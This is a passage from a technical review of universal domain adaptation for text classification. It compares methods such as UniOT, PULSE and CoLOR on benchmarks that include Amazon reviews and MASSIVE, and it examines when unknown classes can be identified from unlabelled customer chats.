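UAN flagged nothing, so its H-score was zero on every pair. The cause may be its fixed threshold, which was carried over from the image experiments. UAN gives each text a weight of d(x) − U(x), where d(x) is domain similarity and U(x) is entropy. If fine-tuned BERT is confident about nearly every text, U(x) stays near 0. Since d(x) cannot be negative, the weight then cannot fall much below 0, and a threshold set lower than that never flags anything. CMU also kept its threshold from the image experiments, but it flagged between 10% and 56% of the unknown texts. Li and colleagues observed in 2026 that most universal methods still rely on thresholds to detect unknown classes, so newer methods could fail on text in the same way.

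Even with a better threshold, however, UAN would have scored below a BERT classifier without adaptation on MASSIVE. UAN rejected nothing, so its shared-class accuracy of 13.0% was the highest it could have reached at any threshold. Even if it had kept that accuracy and flagged every unknown request, its H-score would have been only 23.0%, compared with 41.8% for BERT. UAN's weighted alignment therefore seems to have also damaged the classifier, at least on this pair.

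AdSPT failed in the opposite direction on CLINC-150. It flagged 99% of the unknown requests but classified only 4% of the shared ones correctly. The unstable threshold is surely part of the cause. But when Kim and colleagues replaced the softmax score with cosine similarity, AdSPT flagged only 7% of the unknown requests and still classified only 43% of the shared ones correctly. With cosine similarity, BERT without adaptation flagged 71% of the unknown requests and classified 75% of the shared ones correctly. Unless cosine similarity rejected shared requests far more often than unknown ones, AdSPT had also learned a poor classifier.

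### BERT without adaptation

Kim and colleagues left the source-only baseline out of their main comparison but report its results in the appendix, along with results for two other familiarity scores. The table below gives H-scores in percent.

| Target domain | Source-only, softmax | Source-only, cosine | UDALM, softmax | UDALM, cosine | UniOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuffPost 2013 | 59.6 | 38.9 | 55.2 | 34.1 | 59.1 |
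| HuffPost 2014 | 39.8 | 38.7 | 36.1 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| HuffPost 2015 | 40.3 | 35.1 | 35.6 | 29.6 | 39.8 |
| HuffPost 2016 | 43.5 | 33.4 | 39.3 | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| HuffPost 2017 | 43.6 | 36.6 | 37.1 | 33.5 | 44.4 |
| CLINC-150 | 67.8 | 72.7 | 71.3 | 76.9 | 69.9 |
| MASSIVE | 41.8 | 56.4 | 39.3 | 64.7 | 56.5 |
| Amazon | 19.7 | 21.9 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 49.9 |

With the ordinary softmax threshold, source-only BERT beat UniOT by half a point on the 2013 and 2015 headlines and trailed it by about one point or less in 2016 and 2017. Differences this small are within the variation between runs. The only larger gap was in 2014, when UniOT led by 5.5 points. A company with data like these headlines would gain little from using UniOT instead of ordinary fine-tuning, and would have to match all its messages against one another to do so.

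Source-only BERT had a higher H-score than OVANet on six of the eight pairs, than UDALM on six and than DANN on all eight, though its lead over DANN on Amazon was only 0.04 points. Averaged over the eight pairs, UniOT reached 51.2%, source-only BERT 44.5%, UDALM 42.1%, OVANet 41.0% and AdSPT 39.1%. The HuffPost pairs dominate this average, so it favors methods that do well on headlines. When the four collections are weighted equally, UniOT averages 55.7%, while source-only BERT, OVANet and UDALM are all between 43.5% and 43.7%.

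UniOT transfers to text, but CMU and OVANet at best match no adaptation on most pairs, and UAN doesn't work at all. Kim and colleagues' conclusion that universal methods are "fully transferable" to language therefore seems too strong. They do mention in the appendix that the baseline sometimes wins, and that earlier image experiments found the same.

### Changing the familiarity score

Because the threshold matters so much, Kim and colleagues also tested the closed-set methods with a range of values. On CLINC-150 and the headlines from 2013 to 2016, these methods could beat the universal ones with the right threshold. Kim and colleagues report that the universal methods did better on the 2017 headlines, MASSIVE and Amazon, whatever the threshold.

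On MASSIVE, this conclusion holds only for the softmax score. With cosine similarity and the usual 95% rule, UDALM reached an H-score of 64.7% (standard deviation 0.8 over four runs), eight points above UniOT. Even source-only BERT roughly matched UniOT, at 56.4% against 56.5%. On CLINC-150, UDALM and source-only BERT both beat UniOT with the cosine score.

With cosine similarity, UDALM's accuracy on MASSIVE rose from 38% to 65% for shared classes and from 41% to 64% for unknown classes. A looser threshold on the original score would have raised shared-class accuracy but lowered unknown-class accuracy, so cosine similarity must have separated the two groups of requests better. On the 2013 headlines, switching to cosine similarity seems to have acted mostly like loosening the threshold. UDALM's shared-class accuracy rose from 53% to 60%, while its unknown-class accuracy fell from 58% to 24%.

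The 2017 headlines are also weaker evidence than the sweep suggests. AdSPT beat OVANet by 41.4% to 40.5% at the ordinary threshold, so only UniOT can have been ahead at every threshold. Source-only BERT was 0.7 points behind UniOT without any tuning, and a slightly different threshold might well have put it ahead.

Amazon is therefore the only one of the three hard pairs where the universal methods win under every check. UniOT's H-score there is 49.9%, while the best closed-set result with any of the three familiarity scores is 27.2%, from DANN with cosine similarity.

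Choosing cosine similarity for MASSIVE after seeing the results relies on hindsight. A company with unlabelled chats would have to choose a score in advance, and choosing cosine similarity would have lowered UDALM's results on the headlines by 3 to 21 points. Over all eight pairs, softmax did slightly better for both UDALM and source-only BERT. Cosine similarity may suit user requests and softmax may suit headlines, but two collections of requests are weak evidence for such a rule. Kim and colleagues also had some hindsight, because they used softmax in the main comparison after finding that it performed best. But they made one choice for all pairs, which favours the closed-set methods much less than a separate choice for each pair would.

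DANN gives the oddest results in the appendix. On the 2014 headlines, it flagged 95% of the unknown texts by the softmax score but only 2% by cosine similarity, with which source-only BERT flagged 37%. Alignment would explain the 2%, because if training moves the target vectors in among the source vectors, nearly every target text has a source text close by, whether or not its class is new. With cosine similarity, DANN flagged fewer unknown texts than source-only BERT on seven of the eight pairs, and it also classified fewer shared texts correctly on all eight. Full alignment should cause both losses when the label sets differ.

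Mahalanobis distance did worst, with no H-score above 23.3% for any method on any pair, but a fault in the experiment seems more likely than a fault in the score. On the 2013 headlines, source-only BERT rejected 36% of the unknown texts with this score but got only 10% of the shared ones right. The DDS uses a similar distance and finds the unknown headlines farther away in about 80% of pairs, so the score should have accepted at least 64% of the shared headlines, the proportion of unknown ones it accepted. Most of these shared headlines must then have received a wrong class, yet the same classifier got 64% of all shared headlines right when cosine similarity was used for rejection.

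Another sign of copying is that AdSPT's average accuracies and H-score on MASSIVE are identical to two decimal places in the softmax and cosine tables. Two different scores would be unlikely to produce such a match. On Amazon, its shared-class accuracy also matches in both tables, but its unknown-class accuracy does not. AdSPT's 45.3% on MASSIVE may therefore come from the cosine score. UniOT leads on Amazon either way, since the next-best closed-set method with softmax scored 22.9%.

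### Other choices of shared and unknown classes

The table below compares H-scores on the alphabetical splits (A) of CLINC-150 and MASSIVE with those on the three random splits. Closed-set methods again use the softmax score, and the figures for the random splits are averages over three runs.

| Method | CLINC A | CLINC 1 | CLINC 2 | CLINC 3 | MASSIVE A | MASSIVE 1 | MASSIVE 2 | MASSIVE 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
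| Source-only | 67.8 | 44.6 | 48.1 | 52.3 | 41.8 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 51.6 |
| DANN | 54.9 | 47.9 | 53.2 | 60.4 | 31.8 | 47.2 | 31.4 | 45.2 |
| UDALM | 71.3 | 49.2 | 55.0 | 52.4 | 39.3 | 55.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |
| AdSPT | 7.6 | 31.8 | 48.6 | 46.2 | 45.3 | 45.4 | 38.6 | 47.0 |
| CMU | 45.9 | 40.3 | 38.8 | 40.9 | 16.0 | 21.5 | 18.8 | 28.3 |
| OVANet | 45.5 | 41.8 | 35.9 | 29.2 | 47.1 | 63.9 | 54.3 | 39.9 |
| UniOT | 69.9 | 50.9 | 61.7 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 62.1 | 55.1 | 63.6 |

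The random splits strengthen the case for UniOT, which came first in four of the six and second in the other two, behind DANN once and OVANet once. It beat source-only BERT in all six, by an average of nine points. UAN again flagged no examples as unknown.

The other methods' results depend heavily on the split. OVANet scored 12 points above source-only BERT on the first random split of MASSIVE and 12 below it on the third. DANN scored 13 points below source-only BERT on the alphabetical split of CLINC-150 but above it on all three random splits. AdSPT's H-score of 7.6% was also unusual, as it reached between 32% and 49% on the random splits. Judged on the alphabetical split alone, AdSPT would seem useless for such requests and source-only BERT nearly as good as UniOT.

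CLINC-150 counted as an easy pair, again partly because its classes were split alphabetically. Source-only BERT lost between 16 and 23 points when the classes changed. The evidence that closed-set methods do well on easy shifts therefore comes from one split that happened to be easy and from the 2013 headlines. Kim and colleagues did not repeat the cosine experiments on the random splits, so it is unknown whether UDALM's result on MASSIVE would hold there.

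### How common unknown texts are

The H-score does not depend on how common unknown texts are, but a company may care more about how many messages the program handles correctly overall. If a share u of the target texts is unknown, that is

overall accuracy = (1 − u) × a_shared + u × a_unknown

On Amazon reviews, OVANet's accuracy was 44.5% on shared classes and 42.5% on unknown ones, while UniOT's was 38.6% and 71.0%. OVANet's 5.9-point lead on shared classes cancels out UniOT's 28.5-point lead on unknown ones when 5.9 × (1 − u) = 28.5 × u, where u is the fraction of reviews from unknown classes. This gives u ≈ 0.17, so UniOT classifies more reviews correctly only if more than about 17% of them are from unknown classes.

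The same calculation puts UDALM ahead of OVANet when fewer than about 10% are unknown. All three methods can thus come first on the same data:

| Share of unknown reviews | UDALM | OVANet | UniOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 40.2% |
| 15% | 42.8% | 44.2% | 43.5% |
| 48% | 32.2% | 43.5% | 54.0% |
| H-score in every case | 22.9% | 43.4% | 49.9% |

Ten of the 21 target classes on Amazon are unknown, so the last share is what the benchmark would have if every class had the same number of reviews. On the other seven pairs, OVANet and UniOT handle equally many texts correctly when the unknown share is between 22% and 30%, depending on the pair. UniOT would be the better choice on any of these pairs for a company with 40% of its chats about loyalty, but OVANet would handle more chats correctly on every pair if only 10% were.

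Overall accuracy counts all errors equally, but some errors may harm a company more than others. If assigning a review of an unknown product to a known one does three times as much harm as misclassifying a review of a shared product, UniOT is worth using on Amazon when as few as 6.5% of reviews are unknown.

The calculation also assumes that the accuracies stay fixed when the mixture changes, but they probably won't, because both methods adapt to the target texts they receive, and UniOT compares each text's transported mass with an equal share. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (Chaudhari, Wald and Saria, 2025) found on images that existing methods became much worse at detecting new classes as those classes became rarer, and noted that most benchmarks use large new classes. If UniOT's 71% fell in the same way on text, UniOT would need more unknown reviews to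 overtake OVANet. Running the 2023 benchmark with 5%, 15% and 50% unknown texts would be a quick check, since one experiment takes about an hour on a single graphics processor.

### Text studies since 2023

Nobody seems to have repeated Kim and colleagues' experiments or run newer universal methods such as MLNet on their data. Later work on text has mostly addressed parts of the problem. Chaudhari and colleagues also tested their method with RoBERTa on Amazon reviews, but only in the open case.

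Research on user requests has moved towards sorting unknown requests by intent. In generalized intent discovery, a system learns a classifier for both known and new intents from labelled requests with known intents and unlabelled requests with new ones. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Integration of Old and New Knowledge for Generalized Intent Discovery* that earlier methods concentrate on clustering the unlabelled requests and neglect domain adaptation. A similar complaint led to universal adaptation, although generalized intent discovery requires more than an "unknown" label.

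A survey by Costache and colleagues sorts methods for classifying text with changing classes into three groups: zero-shot learning, open-set learning and Universum learning. Universum learning trains on extra examples that belong to none of the classes of interest. Erlygin and Zaytsev noted in 2026 that many text systems were still built as if no new class could appear.

Better test data exist for the category gap. *Domain Adaptation in Intent Classification Systems* (Atuhurra, Kamigaito and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of BANKING77, a collection of bank customers' requests, that treats 50 of its 77 intents as known and the other 27, chosen for their similarity to the known ones, as unknown. All the requests are about banking, so a test of universal adaptation would still need an added change of style or source.

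## When can shared and unknown classes be told apart at all?

Suppose 150 of the company's 1,000 chats read like "my points are gone, pls fix", and no email mentions points. The company may have started paying refunds as points, in which case these customers are missing a refund and the correct class is billing. Or the points may belong to the loyalty scheme, and the correct output is "unknown". The emails, their labels and the chats are identical in both cases.

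A method that receives only these data must give the same outputs in both worlds. If it marks a share q of the 150 messages "unknown" and files the rest under billing, its error on them is q in the refund world and 1 − q in the loyalty world. These errors sum to one, so the method gets at least half of the messages wrong in at least one world. Neither a better encoder nor a million more chats of the same kind would help. If all 150 messages mean the same thing, a single label could show which world is the real one, but the task provides no labelled chats.

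Any method that works must therefore exclude one of the worlds by assumption. The methods described so far depend on such assumptions, but their papers rarely state them precisely enough to prove anything from them.

### When only the proportions change

Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, allow the proportions of the known classes to change and a new class to appear. But each known class must keep its distribution of texts:

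p_s(x | j) = p_t(x | j) for every source class j

They call this open set label shift. It might fit the company's emails from one year to the next, if warranty questions stop and loyalty questions start but customers still write about billing and delivery in the same way as before. This assumption rules out the refund world, because billing messages that never mentioned points would still never mention them.

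Let π_j be the share of class j in the target domain. The target texts are then a mixture:

p_t(x) = Σ_j π_j p_s(x | j) + π_new p_new(x)

The labelled emails give every p_s(x | j), and the unlabelled messages give p_t(x). If the shares π are also known, subtracting the known classes' contributions from p_t(x) leaves the new class's contribution, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of each class for each message. The problem is therefore to find the shares.

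Even then there can be more than one answer. Suppose each message has one main word, and the words are distributed as follows:

| Main word | Billing emails | Delivery emails | Next year's emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 50% | 25% | 35% |
| parcel | 25% | 50% | 35% |
| late | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| points | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Different mixes of next year's emails would reproduce the last column exactly. One is 60% billing, 20% delivery and 20% a new class whose messages mention parcels and points equally often. Another is 20% billing, 60% delivery and 20% a new class whose messages mention refunds and points equally often.

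This example meets a condition that Garg and colleagues call weak positivity and prove to be necessary when every class occurs in the target domain. There must be some kinds of message that the new class never produces, and on these kinds alone the profiles of the known classes must be linearly independent, so that no profile is a combination of the others. In the first answer the kinds are "refund" and "late", and in the second they are "parcel" and "late". As the table shows, the condition is not sufficient. Two stronger conditions are, and either one is enough:

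- Strong positivity: every known class has some kind of message that no other class produces, whether known or new.
- Separability: the new class never produces a kind of message that the known classes produce, and the profiles of the known classes are linearly independent.

Under strong positivity, a known class's share of the new data can be calculated by division. If 20% of billing messages quote an invoice number, no other message ever does, and 6% of next year's emails quote one, then billing makes up 6/20, or 30%, of those emails. But the labelled emails cannot confirm either condition, because both depend on what the unknown class never produces, and no labelled email belongs to that class.

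### From one known class to several

The simplest version of this problem has a single known class. Positive-unlabelled learning starts from labelled examples of one class, the positives, and an unlabelled mixture of positives and everything else. The task is to estimate the share of positives in the mixture and train a classifier to pick them out. The company would have this problem if it had labelled only billing emails.

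Under strong positivity, several known classes can be handled one at a time, by separating billing from everything else, then delivery from everything else, and so on. Whatever is left over is the new class. But the errors add up, so with 20 known classes, overestimating each share by one percentage point lowers the estimated share of the new class by 20 points. The separate classifiers can also make the opposite error and reject too many examples as new. On the image collection CIFAR-100, they found 99.1% of the new images but classified only 22.6% of the known ones correctly.

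Garg and colleagues therefore solve one positive-unlabelled problem instead of many. Their method, PULSE, has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled emails.
2. Estimate the share of each known class among the unlabelled messages. The estimate relies on messages to which the classifier gives a very high probability for one class, since nearly all of these should belong to it. PULSE keeps only the ratios between the known classes.
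3. Resample the labelled emails so that their classes have these ratios.
4. Treat the resampled emails as positives and the new messages as the unlabelled mixture. Estimate the share of the new class and train a detector f_d(x), the probability that a message belongs to any known class.
5. Combine the detector with the classifier from the first step.

The fourth step has to prevent a large network from memorising the unlabelled messages and classifying them all as new. In each pass through the data, PULSE leaves out the unlabelled messages that the detector rates least likely to be new. The number left out matches the current estimate of how many unlabelled messages belong to known classes.

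The last step weights each class j by w_j, its share among the known-class target messages divided by its share among the labelled emails. If the ratio of billing to delivery to warranty is 40:40:20 in the labelled emails and 50:50:0 in the known-class target messages, the weights are 1.25, 1.25 and 0. Suppose the classifier gives a message probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for these classes, and the detector gives a probability of 0.8 that the message belongs to a known class. Reweighting and rescaling turns the three class probabilities into 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and multiplying by 0.8 gives 0.53, 0.27 and 0. The remaining 0.20 goes to "unknown". PULSE removes a class that has disappeared, and it estimates the size of the new class instead of relying on a preset threshold.

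On the forum posts of 20 Newsgroups, PULSE labelled 62.2% of target texts correctly, counting the new class. Separate positive-unlabelled classifiers reached 52.1%, an adversarial open-set method from image research (BODA) 43.4% and the source-only baseline 39.3%. PULSE's estimate of the new class's share was off by 6 percentage points on average, compared with 37 for the separate classifiers. But the source and target texts were random parts of one collection, so the wording within known topics did not shift. Results from such a split are weak evidence of how well a method would handle a move from email to chat.

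### When the known classes change as well

Chaudhari and colleagues drop the requirement that known classes keep their distribution, and call any change in the known part of the data background shift. They prove that strong positivity is then no longer enough. Their proof is a version of the two-worlds argument, which translates into the running example like this:

| Kind of message | Billing emails | Delivery emails | Chats |
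|---|---|---|---|
| invoice | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| parcel | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| voucher | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| locker | 0% | 10% | 50% |

In one world, the voucher chats are about billing and the locker chats come from a new locker rental service. In the other, the locker chats are about delivery and the voucher chats come from a new gift scheme. Strong positivity holds in both, because only billing messages mention invoices and only delivery messages mention parcels. Under label shift, the lack of invoice and parcel chats would prove that billing and delivery had disappeared, but that inference fails once customers may write differently about the same thing.

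A rule that is right about every chat in one world is wrong about every chat in the other. So for any algorithm, there is a problem on which its expected error is at least 50%, even though the problem satisfies strong positivity and some classifier solves it perfectly.

Chaudhari and colleagues instead use two conditions, separability and support containment. Support containment means that every kind of message from a known class in the target domain can also occur in the source domain, though its frequency may differ between the two. Separability has to cover the source texts as well as the target texts, because in the voucher and locker example a perfect rule exists for the chats in each world, but the new class resembles some of the emails.

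Together, the two conditions imply that a chat belongs to a known class if it could have occurred among the emails, and to a new class otherwise. If messages about points could never have occurred among the emails, containment rules out the refund world and the 150 messages are unknown. But this decision rests on an assumption. If the company does pay refunds as points, the method will be wrong about all 150 messages, and the error can't be detected from the data.

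### Why new vocabulary is a problem

Containment is easy to arrange in the image tests, where Chaudhari and colleagues changed how often different types of indoor scene appear within each known class. It is a strong claim to make about email and chat. Taken literally, it fails if even one customer writes "pkg STILL not here??" in chat and nobody would ever write that in a formal email. The criterion would then label a message about a late parcel as a new class.

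Containment is also hard to check. If one email in 10,000 uses chat slang, a collection of 5,000 emails has a 61% chance of containing none. Containment would still hold, but the company would have no evidence of it, and the method would have no example to learn from.

In practice, containment and separability depend on the encoder's vectors rather than the exact words. An encoder that places "pkg" near "package" may restore containment, because the slangy chat then lands among the delivery emails. But an encoder that ignores too many differences may also place "my points are gone" among the billing emails, and separability is lost. To meet both conditions, the encoder has to discard differences of style while keeping differences of class. Pretraining may well achieve this for common abbreviations, but there is less reason to expect it for the name of a new product or scheme.

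### Flagging as many chats as the emails allow

The method that Chaudhari and colleagues build on these conditions is called CoLOR, for Constrained Learning for Open-set Recognition. Let a(h) be the share of chats that a detector h flags as new and b(h) the share of emails it flags. Since every email belongs to a known class, each flagged email is a false alarm. The basic idea is to

maximise a(h) subject to b(h) ≤ β

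With unlimited data and β = 0, the detector can't flag any kind of message that occurs among the emails. Containment then means that it can't flag chats from known classes, and separability means that it can flag the entire new class without false alarms. The detector that flags the most chats therefore flags exactly the new class.

With limited data, β has to be above zero, and containment gives less protection. Suppose 1% of emails but 30% of known-class chats contain slang. A detector that flags every message containing slang stays within a limit of 1% but still rejects 30% of the chats it should classify. Wald and Saria had earlier proved an error bound for small models that depends on how common something rare in the source domain can become in the target domain.

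CoLOR turns the problem around for training. It fixes the share of chats to flag and minimises the false alarms:

1. Choose several guesses â for the share of new messages. The experiments use ten, from 0.02 to 0.45.
2. Put one classifier for the known classes and one novelty head per guess on top of the same encoder. A head is a small output layer with its own parameters.
3. Train each novelty head to flag at least a share â of the chats while flagging as few emails as possible.
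4. On emails and chats kept out of training, discard every head that flags 1% of the emails or more. Of the rest, keep the head that flags the most chats.

For a head with score h_â(x), the third step amounts to the loss

L_â = mean over emails of ℓ(h_â(x)) + λ_â [â − mean over chats of σ(h_â(x))]

Here ℓ is the logistic loss for flagging an email, and the sigmoid function σ smooths the yes-or-no decision. The multiplier λ_â grows while the head flags too few chats and shrinks once it flags enough. All heads train in one run, along with the classifier for the known classes, whereas earlier work trained a separate model for each guess.

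Suppose loyalty messages make up 40% of the chats. Four of the heads might then give these results on the held-out messages:

| Guess â | Emails flagged | Chats flagged | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.2% | 11% | allowed |
| 0.30 | 0.5% | 31% | allowed |
| 0.40 | 0.8% | 40% | chosen |
| 0.45 | 3.0% | 45% | discarded |

No loyalty messages are left for the last head to flag, so it flags chats that resemble emails, which raises its false alarms. This choice requires no target labels. The guesses stop at 0.45 because larger new classes are easy to find by reading a few random texts. To set the range for other data, Chaudhari and colleagues suggest treating a known class as unknown and testing at which shares the method can find it.

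The choice of head fails if style alone separates the domains. If punctuation distinguishes every chat from every email, a head can flag 45% of the chats without any false alarms, whether or not those chats are the loyalty messages. On the held-out data, this looks the same as success. The company could still suspect a problem if a head easily flags far more chats than seems plausible.

### The plain source-versus-target classifier

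A simpler detector uses only a domain classifier and treats the most chat-like texts as new. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the classifier's score approaches log(p_t(x) / p_s(x)). Under the same two conditions, this limit is infinite for the new class and finite for the known ones, so the simpler detector would also work.

With limited data, training a classifier to tell chats from emails rewards the wrong distinction. Training penalises the classifier for every chat it labels as an email, including the billing and delivery chats, so it learns whatever separates all chats from all emails. If the new class is small, the change in style separates them better than the new class does. A CoLOR head has to flag only its assigned share of the chats and can leave the rest on the email side.

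Chaudhari and colleagues prove an extreme difference in a simplified setting. There is one known class, the detector is linear, and each text is a vector with random noise and more dimensions than there are training texts. The known class moves along one direction between the domains, and the new class lies along another. Both detectors are the shortest weight vectors w that satisfy their constraints:

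- Source-versus-target classifier: w·x ≤ −1 for source texts and w·x ≥ 1 for target texts
- CoLOR: w·x ≤ 0 for source texts and w·x ≥ 1 for target texts

If the new class is rare and its signal is weak compared with the shift, then with high probability the plain classifier's AUROC is below 0.5 and CoLOR's is above 0.9. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the plain classifier tends to rank target texts from known classes as more likely to be new than texts from the new class. The proof shows that this classifier can easily fit the training data by following the shift and memorising the noise in the few new texts, without using the direction of the new class.

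The theorem's conditions are far from the company's situation. If there are as many source texts as target texts, the new class must make up less than 0.2% of the target, and the other conditions require at least 65,536 target texts. The vectors must have more dimensions than there are texts, while BERT's have several hundred. The simplified CoLOR requires a high score for every target text, while the trained one requires it for only a share of them. The theorem shows that the plain classifier can fail badly where CoLOR succeeds, but not how often this happens with text.

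In a simulation in the same setting, both methods got worse as the conditions weakened. With 15% new examples and the two directions at right angles, CoLOR had an AUROC of 0.94 and the plain classifier 0.51. The scores fell to 0.88 and 0.41 at 45 degrees, and to 0.69 and 0.27 at 22.5 degrees. At about 11 degrees, CoLOR was also worse than guessing, at 0.29. A new topic that arrives with its own slang could be such a case.

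### The test on Amazon reviews

Chaudhari and colleagues tested CoLOR on Amazon reviews from six product categories: digital music, industrial and scientific supplies, luxury beauty, musical instruments, prime pantry and software. Each category in turn served as the new class while the other five were known. As in the 2023 text benchmark, the sentiment of reviews in the known categories differed between the domains. The training data contained at most 500 positive and 500 negative reviews per category. Training adjusted only two layers on top of a frozen RoBERTa. They used five random splits per category, for a total of 30 runs.

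One overview in the paper gives the share of new reviews as 7%, but in the detailed results the shares range from 7% to 32% and average 16%. The figures for reviews and CIFAR-100 seem to be swapped in the overview.

Besides AUROC and OSCR, the test uses AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are new, and recall is the share of new texts that the detector flags. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. A random ranking has an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of texts that are new, which is 0.16 in this test.

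| Method | AUROC | AUPRC | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-versus-target classifier | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| uPU | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| BODA | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| ARPL | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| CAC | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| PULSE | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| CoLOR | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

uPU is a positive-unlabelled method that corrects the plain classifier's loss for the known texts among the unlabelled ones. A variant called nnPU gave identical results. ARPL and CAC learn from the source texts alone.

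CoLOR detected new categories best on average, but it led uPU by only 0.03 in both AUPRC and AUROC, and the standard deviations were 0.08 or more. It had the highest AUPRC in 21 of the 30 runs and the highest AUROC in 16. PULSE did poorly, which is unsurprising because it assumes that known classes keep their wording, and in this test they didn't.

The averages also obscure two cases in which CoLOR did worse than CAC and ARPL, which use no target text. With industrial supplies as the new class, CoLOR's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.74 for CAC and 0.72 for ARPL. With prime pantry, CoLOR scored 0.72 and the other two both scored 0.74. Adapting to unlabelled reviews therefore doesn't always help. Despite its better detection overall, CoLOR only tied with BODA and ARPL on OSCR, which also requires assigning known reviews to the right class.

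The Amazon review categories do not fully satisfy separability. The researchers trained a classifier with the correct labels to tell new categories from known ones, and it did not exceed 0.98 on both AUROC and AUPRC, their threshold for separability. CoLOR's result is therefore evidence that the method tolerates some overlap between classes, but it does not confirm the theory. The shift was also in sentiment, which probably changes the wording much less than a move from email to chat.

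### Smaller new classes

Another experiment on the same reviews used smaller shares for some of the new categories. The table gives the AUPRC for the three categories whose share clearly changed.

| New category | Share of new reviews | Source-versus-target classifier | uPU | CoLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instruments | 32% | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Musical instruments | 16% | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
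| Industrial and scientific | 22% | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Industrial and scientific | 12% | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Digital music | 11% | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Digital music | 5% | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

Part of the drop is automatic, because precision falls when a smaller share of the texts are new. If a detector has a precision of 76% when 32% of reviews are new, its precision drops to about 56% when 16% are new. CoLOR's fall from 0.76 to 0.55 on musical instruments is close to this, so its ranking may barely have worsened. By the same rough calculation, uPU should have fallen from 0.73 to 0.52, but it fell to 0.45.

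On all three categories, CoLOR's lead over uPU grew as the new class shrank, from 0.01–0.03 to 0.05–0.11. This fits the theory, which predicts that constrained training helps most with rare classes. But the evidence is weak, since the standard deviations on digital music were 0.15 for CoLOR and 0.12 for uPU.

The absolute AUPRC probably matters more to a company. When 5% of reviews belong to new categories, an AUPRC of 0.35 means that about two of every three flagged reviews belong to a known category, averaged over recall levels. That may be good enough for choosing messages for a person to read, but hardly for rejecting them automatically.

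### A bound that needs the missing labels

CoLOR's guarantees concern the detection of new classes. Li and colleagues instead bound the whole target error in universal adaptation, and derive an image method called JAUA from the bound. With simplified symbols, it reads

E_target ≤ E_source + λ₁ E_unknown + λ₂ E_shared − G + C √(2D) + A + B

- E_source is the average loss on the source texts.
- E_unknown and E_shared are the parts of the target loss that come from unknown and shared classes.
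- G collects two terms that are large when the classifier does not mistake shared source texts for unknown or source-private ones.
- D is the chi-square divergence between the two domains' joint distributions of inputs and labels for the shared classes. It is zero when they match.
- C depends on the largest possible losses, and A and B are positive constants.

The theorem as printed has a plus sign between C and the square root, but the paper's derivation and training objective multiply them.

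The proof first splits the target loss into its shared and unknown parts. It then replaces losses on shared target texts with losses on shared source texts, which adds a term that depends on how much the two joint distributions differ. The bound explains why aligning texts together with their labels could help, while aligning all texts regardless of class can cause negative transfer.

The company can't use the theorem to predict how well the classifier will do on the chats. Computing E_unknown requires knowing which chats belong to unknown classes, and computing E_shared and D requires knowing the correct classes of the rest. Even G depends on knowing which source classes are shared. A and B exist, but the theorem doesn't give their values.

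The bound would be weak even with labels. The target loss is the sum of E_unknown and E_shared, so E_unknown appears on both sides. In all of JAUA's experiments λ₁ was 1, so the term cancels out and the bound places no limit on the loss from unknown classes. The factor C is also large. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, C is 5, and a divergence of 0.02 adds 5 × √0.04 = 1 to the bound, which is already the highest average loss a classifier can have.

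JAUA fills in the missing labels with its own predictions. It first marks a target input "unknown" if a classifier's confidence is below a threshold. Then, over up to 20 rounds, it aligns a growing share of the inputs it predicts to be in shared classes and updates all the labels. JAUA had the best average results on all six image datasets. But Li and colleagues set most of its parameters by grid search, including a threshold that ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 across datasets, and they did not test it on text.

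A bound estimated from predicted labels can't guarantee low error. If JAUA confidently labels the 150 messages about points as billing, its estimates of E_unknown, E_shared and D are the same in the refund and loyalty worlds, so the estimated bound is equally low in both. The estimates may be accurate in the refund world, but in the loyalty world 15% of all chats are misclassified.

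## What happens when the two label sets overlap very little?

Suppose the company's email classifier has 60 classes instead of three. The new chat line handles only 10 of them and adds 5 new ones, so 50 classes never occur in the chats. On images, a large number of such source-private classes can make universal methods perform worse than no adaptation at all.

### How absent classes do harm

Researchers first studied the problem in the partial case, where the target domain has no new classes. *Partial Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2018) gives the example of a source with televisions, chairs and mugs, and a target with only chairs and mugs. The television class causes negative transfer when the network has to tell chairs from mugs. The company's case is more severe. If all 60 email classes are the same size, an exact match between email and chat vectors would put five sixths of the chats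 in regions that belong to classes absent from the chat data.

*A Balanced and Uncertainty-aware Approach for Partial Domain Adaptation* (2020) counters negative transfer by mixing a few source images into the target data during alignment, so that the classes in the two domains match better. For the company, this would mean adding some emails to the chats. Warranty emails could then match other warranty emails, and fewer chats would be wrongly matched to them. But the method assumes that the chats contain no new classes. The paper also describes how a source image may have a fairly high score for a wrong class, and alignment then passes this uncertainty on to nearby unlabelled target images. A separate training loss addresses this by pushing the scores of all wrong classes towards the same low level.

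Absent classes can lower accuracy even without alignment, because each one gives the classifier another wrong answer to choose. *Training-Free Label Space Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* shows this with models that compare images with class names. Removing the names of source-private classes, or adding those of target-private classes, raised the H-score substantially without any training. The company can't remove the 50 names, though, because it doesn't know which they are.

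### Worse than the source-only baseline

Fang, Lu and Lin examined this kind of mismatch on images in *Tackling Dimensional Collapse toward Comprehensive Universal Domain Adaptation*. They measure it by the source-private share:

π_s = |S \ T| / |S ∪ T|

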